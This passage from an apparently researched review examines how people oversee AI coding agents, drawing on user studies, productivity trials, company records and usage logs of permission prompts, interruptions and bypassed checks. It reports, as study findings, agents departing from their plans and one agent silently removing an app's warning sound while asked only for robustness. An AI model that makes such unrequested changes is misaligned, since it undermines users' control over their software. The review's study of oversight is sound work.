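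### A map of the project

Several research groups have tried to help people check the right things rather than just spend longer checking. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) added a map of the software to a coding agent's chat window. The map shows up to about eight parts of the project, with labels for what each does and arrows for how they work together. A part blinks while the agent works on it and stays highlighted after a change. The user can click on a part to see details or request a change to it.

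Sixteen developers worked on three tasks in an existing text-formatting program, with 15 minutes for each task. Each task built on the one before. Eight developers had the map, and the other eight had only the chat. Afterwards they all answered questions about the project. The table gives each group's median scores; some questions count toward more than one score.

| | With map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
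| Understanding of the features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Understanding of how parts relate (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Knowledge of where the code is (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Minutes on the first task | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Minutes on the second task | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Minutes on the third task | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Trust in the agent (4–20) | 17 | 18 |

Both groups earned only about a third of the points on questions about features an agent had just built for them, even though they could look at the project while answering. The map seems to have changed what people understood more than it increased how much they understood, but with eight people in each group, even that change could be due to chance. The clearest difference was in pace. Everyone in the chat-only group with complete timings slowed down after the first task, while the map group hardly did. Chou and colleagues hadn't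 planned that comparison and treat it as something for a later study to test.

The experiment can't show whether the map helps people catch errors, because it included no planted defects and every solution passed its tests. According to the logs, the map was updated 19 times with the parts that the agent had changed, but participants looked into one of those parts after only nine of the updates. All eight people with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. People in both groups also described pasting the task description into the chat, which they could do without understanding the project.

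### Checking the plan first

Developers can also focus their checking by deciding, before any coding, what the finished software must do. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) introduces a tool that turns an agent's plan into a structured document. The developer can challenge an assumption, edit a step or add an acceptance criterion, which is a statement that the finished software has to satisfy. Testing the criterion "A charge and an equal refund add up to zero" would have revealed the billing defect.

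Sixteen developers tried both Waypoint and the plan modes built into Claude Code and Codex. With Waypoint, more of their comments were about how the software should behave and how to verify it, and they felt more in control. They also took longer to review the plan.

Of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues first interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. Felder and colleagues also cite interviews in which developers did the opposite and relied on the plan to save effort on code review. Someone who does both gives little attention to either the plan or the code. Relying on the plan is also risky because agents often depart from their plans, according to another study they cite.

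### An agent that learns when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) starts with a survey of 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their own understanding of the code, and ten about security flaws. But they didn't want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

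Hedwig, a coding agent, adjusts how often it asks the developer for approval. The developer can set firm rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, which the software enforces regardless of what the agent proposes. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it affects, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In one demonstration, actions scoring above 0.9 ran silently, those between 0.2 and 0.9 ran but were listed for later inspection, and those below 0.2 made the agent stop and ask. Each answer from the developer updates the scoring model's weights.

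Shukla and colleagues tested this on 11 file changes with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. A separate AI model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes and the permissive one about none. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Code written instructions describing each developer's preferences.

| | Needed check-ins made, cautious developer | Unneeded check-ins, cautious developer | Unneeded check-ins, permissive developer |
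|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written preferences | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Hedwig asked every time it should have, but it sometimes asked unnecessarily. This was a single run on two routine tasks, with no real developers. The comparison also left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts.

A bigger concern is that such an agent may learn from mistaken approvals. When a developer approves a change, Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about similar ones. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people handed in 43 of 71 silently defective solutions, mostly with high confidence. If Hedwig's users did the same, each of those approvals would make it ask less often about the kind of change they are bad at checking. Hedwig also considers failed tests and how carefully the developer reviews, but failed tests don't help with silent defects, and careful-looking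 behaviour is a weak sign of effective oversight. Users can withdraw permission for a kind of change, but first they have to discover that something went wrong.

### Reviewing one's own system for months

Researchers know that people missed 43 defects in the main experiment because the researchers had planted them. At work, nobody has a complete list of defects to check against. In a laboratory, researchers can also give different people the same task, vary one thing and see what changes. Short artificial tasks may be the best method available for finding out *how* checking fails.

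The laboratory results are much less useful for predicting how often checking fails in a real job. Suppose the ticket company merges 200 agent-written changes a month, and we guess that ten contain a silent defect. At the laboratory's average rate, its developers would catch about four. They would catch one if all the defects were as hard to spot as the back-to-back classes, and seven or eight if all were as easy as the refunds.

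Developers may do better on their own systems, because they know what the software is for and have to deal with any defects they miss. One laboratory participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would get more checking. Colleagues, customers and later tests can also reveal a defect that the first reviewer missed.

Other differences, though, could make defects easier to miss at work. A third of the laboratory tasks contained a silent defect, and the feedback gave participants good reason to expect one. If defects are rarer at work, people may miss a larger share of them, as they do with other rare targets. Each task was also a single function, whereas a real change can span many files. And a laboratory session can't show the effects of delegating for months and slowly losing track of how the system works, which 12 of the 21 developers in the Hedwig survey feared.

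In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary work. Twelve people, mostly doctoral students and engineers, used a tool for a week on software they were already building. After each change by an agent, the tool drew a diagram of the parts the agent had added, altered or removed. One developer, who had asked an agent to make an Android app "more robust", noticed a "-1" in the diagram and discovered that the agent had also removed a sound that warned users of problems. Another, who had asked for a web app to be split into modules, became suspicious when the diagram showed no new ones, and the code turned out to be broken.

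These were real unwanted changes in code that people cared about. But the study had no comparison group, and nobody knows how many other changes the 12 people missed. Ten said the tool made them more confident in their understanding of their system, while only two said it made them trust the agent more. Sahni and colleagues regard that as the right kind of confidence. They may be right, but in the laboratory, confidence did not separate successful checks from unsuccessful ones.

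A week is still a short time, but Felder and colleagues cite a longer study by Yu and colleagues. It found that reviewers approved agents' pull requests more often and wrote fewer comments on the code as they saw more of them. The reviewers may have become complacent, but the agents may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which changes needed a close look. Approval rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show how many approved changes were defective.

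## Time, output and skill: trials and company records

The developer who handled the ticket spent 14 minutes on a fix that took 58 minutes from start to finish. Whether that saved any time depends on how long the fix would have taken by hand, which nobody can observe for a single task. Researchers can estimate the average time by hand for a large group of tasks by randomly choosing which ones developers may do with AI.

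### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

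The plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, and the tools are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still relevant because many later claims about time savings rely on developers' own reports.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The range for the returning developers runs from 38% faster to 9% slower, and the range for the new ones from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both include no effect.

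METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers were turning the study down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

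The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks, and large open-ended ones, where AI might have helped more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates how much such choices affect the second trial's result. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, the estimated speedup rises from 6% to about 20%.

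METR thinks developers probably worked faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. In May 2026 it turned to a survey about the speed and value people gained from AI. METR (2026) describes surveys as a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities.

Some developers in the second trial also struggled to record their time because they did unrelated work while an agent ran. This is a basic difficulty in measuring delegation. If the ticket developer would have needed 40 minutes to fix the receipts by hand, the job took 45% longer with the agent but required 65% less of the developer's attention. Neither figure includes the time the developer lost finding their place again in the design document.

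### Who chooses to use agents

Company records cover far more people than trials do, but those people usually chose whether to use the tools. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and a difference of that size could appear even if auto mode had no effect.

Suppose a company has 100 busy developers who each merge 11 pull requests a week, with or without auto mode, and 100 less busy ones who each merge seven. Three-quarters of the busy developers turn on auto mode, but only a quarter of the others do. Auto mode users then average ten pull requests a week and everyone else averages eight, so the users merge 25% more. Auto mode may well help by removing waits for approval, but we can't tell from the published figure how much of the difference is due to auto mode and how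 much is due to which developers turn it on.

Comparing people with their own earlier output removes much of this problem. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) makes this comparison at Microsoft, which began a wide rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. The study followed active engineers who used either tool in the first full week of the rollout. It estimated how much they would have merged without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never used either one. Over the next four months, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading.

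As a check, the researchers tested for an effect as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found none. A long-standing difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The check can't rule out that people took up the tools just as they were starting a busy period. In a separate analysis, engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks without them, but their work may also have been easier in those weeks. Microsoft's engineers already had other AI tools, so the study measures what these agents added to those tools.

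Comparisons between products are even harder to interpret. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found about twice the gain for Copilot CLI as for Claude Code. They work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and acknowledge that this may have influenced their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a much larger rise in activity among adopters of Claude Code than among adopters of another GitHub agent. The studies used different measures, and the people who choose each product probably differ too.

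### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

It reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

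He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers who weren't using AI in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.46 times. That comparison leaves out any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as from AI tools not recorded in the usage logs, so the full effect of AI could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09 times. The gain was much larger in newer projects than in older ones, where it was small enough to be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which people worked on mature code they knew well.

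The records show no sign that developers worked less. They were active in the code on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Some of this increase is an artefact, because every extra pull request leaves another timestamp. The records also omit meetings, design work and time spent away from the computer. Still, the company had asked for more output, which gave developers little reason to work less.

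The extra code gave reviewers more work. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

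For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. By the percentages above, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review. Michaela Greiler, a code review specialist quoted by the trade publication LeadDev, calls the habit of approving AI-written changes with little scrutiny "code review surrender".

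The share of pull requests that developers later reverted stayed flat or fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and defects can go unnoticed for a long time. Bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

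### When review becomes the limit

A team can write twice as much code without finishing twice as much work. Suppose the ticket company's developers write 40 changes a week by hand, and each change takes three hours to write and half an hour to review. Review then takes 20 hours a week, and the team sets aside 25.

With agents, each change takes an hour of a developer's attention, and the team writes 80 changes a week. It has 25 hours a week for review, enough for only 50 changes, so finished output rises by 25% and the review queue grows by 30 changes a week. After four weeks, 120 changes are waiting, and a developer who submits another will wait 12 working days for a review, even if the agent wrote it in 20 minutes.

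The team can get out of this in several ways. The hours in the table include both writing and review.

| | Changes written per week | Minutes per review | Changes finished | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 | 30 | 40 | 140 |
| Agents, same hours for review | 80 | 30 | 50 | 105 |
| Agents, more hours for review | 80 | 30 | 80 | 120 |
| Agents, shorter reviews | 80 | 19 | 80 | 105 |
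| Agents, no increase in output | 40 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

Agents save the most time if the company doesn't ask for more output. If it wants 80 changes and reviews them all properly, the team saves only 20 hours a week. With shorter reviews it saves 35 hours, but it will probably miss more defects. Spending more hours on review works only if the people with spare time know the system well enough to review changes to it.

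Demirer and colleagues found a similar narrowing in data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier, then compared how the two groups' output changed. These are the gains they attribute to agents that work alongside the developer:

| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
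| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases of finished software | 20% |

Their headline figures are larger, at 180% more commits and 30% more releases. They added together the effects of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. The code completion estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022, so no single group of developers recorded the full increase. The percentages also give occasional programmers the same weight as very busy ones. Among the busiest quarter of developers, agents that work alongside them raised commits by 62%.

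Activity could rise sharply after adoption because people try new tools when they are busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that don't use AI. Adopters of GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting rise in commits, while adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting rise of about 23%. Being busy could therefore explain part of the effect on commits, but not most of it.

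Their explanation for the narrowing is that people remain a bottleneck at the later stages. In their model, if one stage produces A times as much as before and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the next stage's output depends on the incoming work, and σ is how easily incoming work can substitute for human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, an illustrative value, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

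The model is a simplification, since a company can move people from writing to reviewing, as in the third row of the ticket company's table. The estimate of σ also depends on human effort being the reason for the narrowing, but there are other possible reasons. Agents may write wordier code, which inflates the line count, and a team that releases software once a month may keep that schedule and put more into each release.

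More releases don't necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them, and faster review wouldn't solve either problem.

### What people learn while AI writes the code

A developer who saves time on a task may learn less from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

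The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though reports of the study often call it a 17% drop. The AI group's weakness was most noticeable in debugging, a skill that supervisors of coding agents particularly need. AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

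They watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Delegated everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then delegated more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
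| Relied on it repeatedly for debugging | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people with the highest scores also let AI write their code, so delegation doesn't have to prevent learning. They spent only four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But the six groups were very small, with 26 people in total, and people chose their own approach, so the most curious or capable may have asked better questions.

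The assistant in that experiment answered in a chat window, whereas *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edited the code itself. Fifty-four computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used the agent, and the other used a restricted chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets.

The agent group finished faster and produced more accurate code, but scored much lower on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. Both groups then had to add features using only the restricted chatbot. The agent group did somewhat better because it started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent group did worse.

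Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better in both groups. In the agent group, though, weaker students' first versions were as accurate as those of stronger students, so a teacher or manager who looked only at the finished work couldn't have told who understood it.

Students who accepted the agent's changes without looking at them averaged 62% on the questions, compared with 78% for those who accepted each file separately. These groups had only six and seven people, and the more careful group knew more beforehand. It still scored below the chatbot group's average. Reading an agent's changes may therefore be a poor substitute for writing code, at least for students who don't know a test is coming. Professional developers may behave differently when they expect to maintain the code for years.

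### From one person's code to a team's system

Both experiments measured learning or understanding soon after a single piece of work. They provide good evidence that people can finish a task with AI but learn or understand less. They don't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have, or that the effect accumulates over years. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data can't settle whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it, and experiments test unaided skill only in narrow settings. Fan proposes linking usage records, with consent, to independent skill tests, and varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

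The claim that whole teams are losing their understanding of their systems needs a different kind of evidence. Some researchers call this loss cognitive debt, because a team that saves effort now may have to make up that effort when something breaks. A team can understand a system that no single member fully understands, as long as someone knows each part and the others know whom to ask. If each developer learns 20% less about the code, the team may lose very little, or it may be left with nobody who understands a particular part, such as how refunds work.

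The company in He and colleagues' study shows how this could happen. Code review spreads knowledge as well as catching defects, because it gives a second person a reason to read the change. By April 2026, about a third of the company's pull requests had no human reviewer, and AI had written most of the code. For many changes, the only person who might have understood them was the developer who set the task. But nobody tested what the 802 developers knew about their systems, before or after. Developers also forget code they wrote by hand, and leave companies without explaining it.

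A company could test the claim by regularly asking developers to explain, without AI, how parts of their own system work, and comparing their answers for code that people wrote with their answers for code that agents wrote. It could also record how long teams take to diagnose faults in each kind of code. Pull request counts wouldn't test the claim, because they rise whether or not anyone understands the code.

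## How much independence users grant: usage logs

Agents' usage logs are better evidence of how closely people supervise them than counts of pull requests, which show how much work people delegate. The logs record how long each turn lasted, which permission settings applied and when the user stepped in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One came from Claude Code and included samples of 500,000 sessions, 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The other consisted of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. The researchers could follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but could see the other companies' tool calls only individually. They couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they used Claude for classification.

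### How long agents run

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns, so a typical user would see one turn this long in about 250 sessions.

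Two later sources give longer extremes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from companies, mostly from spring 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs.

| Claude Code data | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 | about 45 seconds | under 25 minutes |
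| Anthropic | Early January 2026 | about 45 seconds | over 45 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | January to September 2026 | about 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The users and counting rules differ between rows, so the rows can't be read as a trend. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, so no turn can be shorter than one minute. It also includes time when the agent is waiting. One agent in its data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

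Jellyfish Research also reports low human involvement in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. But it defines a turn as a stretch of work between human inputs, and involvement as the share of that time in which the person was active, so a long turn almost has to show low involvement. Someone who read the agent's output for an hour without typing would apparently count as uninvolved.

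Anthropic argues that models can handle more independence than people give them. Its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, and that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The argument is weak because METR's figure measures how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs, as Anthropic acknowledges. A turn may also be short because the user wanted something small.

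### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People changed how they supervised Claude Code as they used it more.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". Alternatively, a more independent agent may give its user more occasions to step in, even if the user watches no more closely than before.

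A rough calculation shows how much the change of method could explain by itself. Suppose people interrupt a fraction *a* of turns with auto-approve on and a fraction *m* with it off, regardless of experience, and that turns divide between the two settings as sessions do. Then

0.2a + 0.8m = 5%
0.4a + 0.6m = 9%

which gives a = 21% and m = 1%. Interruptions would have to be 21 times as common with auto-approve on. Some difference is likely, because a user who can refuse at a prompt has less need to press Escape, but 21 times is a lot. Anthropic didn't publish the two rates. Probably something else changes with experience too.

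Experienced users may interrupt more often per turn because each turn involves more work. In Anthropic's follow-up, a prompt from a novice at the task set off about five actions, and a prompt from an expert set off 12. If every action is equally likely to be interrupted, a 5% interruption rate over five actions becomes nearly 12% over 12. Anthropic observed only 9% for experienced users, so they could be interrupting less often per action. The comparison is loose, since expertise at a task isn't the same as long use of Claude Code.

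People are delegating harder tasks, which would have a similar effect. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of OpenAI's Codex. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share had risen to 25.6%.

Experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures by experience cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, weekends included. People who disliked the tool had presumably left long before then. Part of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore be due to who keeps using the tool rather than what they learn.

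Other records don't show interruptions rising over time. Among the open-source developers, Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in roughly 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the rate changed little between January and September 2026. Within Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that how often people step in depends at least partly on how often the agent goes wrong.

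The logs are good evidence that some people keep supervising the agent after they turn off permission prompts. But they can't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of the agent's errors, because nobody knows how many errors it made.

### Why agents stop and people interrupt

Claude sorted the reasons for stops and interruptions into groups. The table gives the five most common of each.

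| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
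| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they do so to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Many of the other interruptions happened because users were impatient or already had what they needed, so they are weak evidence that users were monitoring the agent closely.

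Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent may therefore have some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Baumann and colleagues, however, found that Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. They may have counted only questions asked through a special tool, which would leave out questions typed at the end of an ordinary reply.

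Most correction in the logs came after the agent had stopped. In about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that it had failed. They did this roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. The 46% figure is approximate, because a small AI model labelled the prompts and agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 test cases. About 16% of the sessions also came from the company that makes the logging tool. Even so, the difference is large, partly because turns are short and an agent that finishes in 20 seconds leaves little time to interrupt.

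Some interruptions don't require monitoring. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan for the user to judge, although such steps made up only 0.1% of all its tool calls. Redirecting the agent at that point is closer to rejecting a plan than to catching a mistake in progress.

### Less involvement in complex tasks

In records from agents built by other companies, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. People can't easily approve each step when there are hundreds of them, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users who grant more independence anyway.

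Both percentages are probably too high. Researchers found that Claude was nearly always right when it identified no human involvement, but it sometimes identified involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates comments handles text written by people who aren't supervising it. However, someone may have checked the finished work in a system that Anthropic can't observe.

Anthropic also estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and that 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000 in the sample, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some of these may have been simulations, since a log of tool calls doesn't show whether a trade or a deletion really happened.

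Users can be less involved in each step and still direct the task. In Anthropic's follow-up study, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The agent took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions. The percentages of decisions weight them all equally, so the agent's choice of how the ticket company's receipts treat a customer with no time zone counts as one execution decision, the same as its choice of a file name.

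### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and concluded that many people were clicking by reflex. They may have been, but the approval rate isn't enough to show it.

Let q be the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, d the chance that the user catches one, and f the chance that the user refuses an acceptable request. Then

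refusal rate = q × d + (1 − q) × f

Only the 3% on the left comes from the log. Very different reviewers can produce that number, as shown by the hypothetical reviewers below, who each see 1,000 prompts.

| Reviewer | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is always right | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random without reading | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
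| Catches everything bad, and refuses some harmless commands as a matter of taste | 5 | 5 | 25 | 97% |

Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Its experiment with planted commands, in which testers caught 13.6%, is better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which commands were bad.

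Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they don't approve every dialogue by habit. But the rate doesn't show that they read plans 13 times as carefully as commands. A plan is a draft, and users often reject one just to ask for a change, as when the ticket developer wanted the refund emails included. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command that runs the tests.

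### Rules, bypasses and defaults

The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users who let the agent run almost anything without a prompt could be either nearly half or about a quarter.

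A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at least once bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure would count a developer who clicked the button once for a harmless command that runs tests the same as one who lets every command through every day.

These settings affect the approval rate too. Rules remove familiar commands from the prompts, which should leave a larger proportion of unusual ones. People who bypass all prompts have no answers to count. An earlier Anthropic post gave an approval rate of 93%, but neither post explains its counting method, so the rise to 97% may not mean that people became less careful.

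Logs of settings reflect the default as well as the user's trust. At the time of the February study, Claude Code required manual approval unless the user changed that setting. Some of the rise in auto-approve with experience may be people finding the setting they had wanted all along. Now that auto mode is the default for many new users, a log of their first session would show an agent working without manual approval, even though they had not decided to trust it.

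### What a log would show of the receipt fix

Usage logs would leave out much of the ticket developer's morning. Claude Code's log would contain a plan the developer changed at 9:05, a permission prompt that went unanswered from 9:10 to 9:14, a correction at 9:18 and the end of the turn at 9:24.

An analyst with only the log would probably misjudge the developer's attention at three points. The developer hadn't seen the prompt during the four minutes it was waiting, but the delay could pass for careful reading. The correction at 9:18 came from a lucky glance, though it looks like active monitoring. The developer read all 41 changed lines in a different program half an hour after the log's last entry at 9:24, so in the log they seem to have accepted the work unread.

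Interviews and observation can fill some of these gaps. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes people using a tool that displays the full record of an agent's work. They usually began with the conversation, used an overview to find the part that mattered to them, and looked at the details there, rather than following the record from start to finish. Some mostly cared about the final result and trusted the agent with the steps, while others inspected the record often to keep a stronger sense of control. People can therefore monitor an agent actively without watching it continuously, but an ordinary log wouldn't record what they looked at or what they wanted to know.

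### One person per pull request

GitHub records some of what happens after the agent stops. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examines 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in 2,361 popular open-source projects. In 78.9% of the pull requests, one person both reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and no human added code. Two or more people took part in the remaining 11.3%.

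(The 78.9% corresponds to 19,488 pull requests, which is 77% of the full sample. Raida and Hou left out some rare combinations, which may explain the difference.)

If the one person overseeing a pull request also set the task, nobody with a fresh view has checked the change. But Raida and Hou didn't compare these pull requests with ones that people wrote in the same projects, so the study doesn't show that agents reduced the number of reviewers. Many of the projects had few reviewers to begin with. The 343 projects with five or fewer contributors averaged 50.2 agent-written pull requests each, while larger ones averaged about six. By those averages, more than half the pull requests came from the smaller projects. Single-person oversight was also the most common arrangement in large projects, though by a smaller margin.

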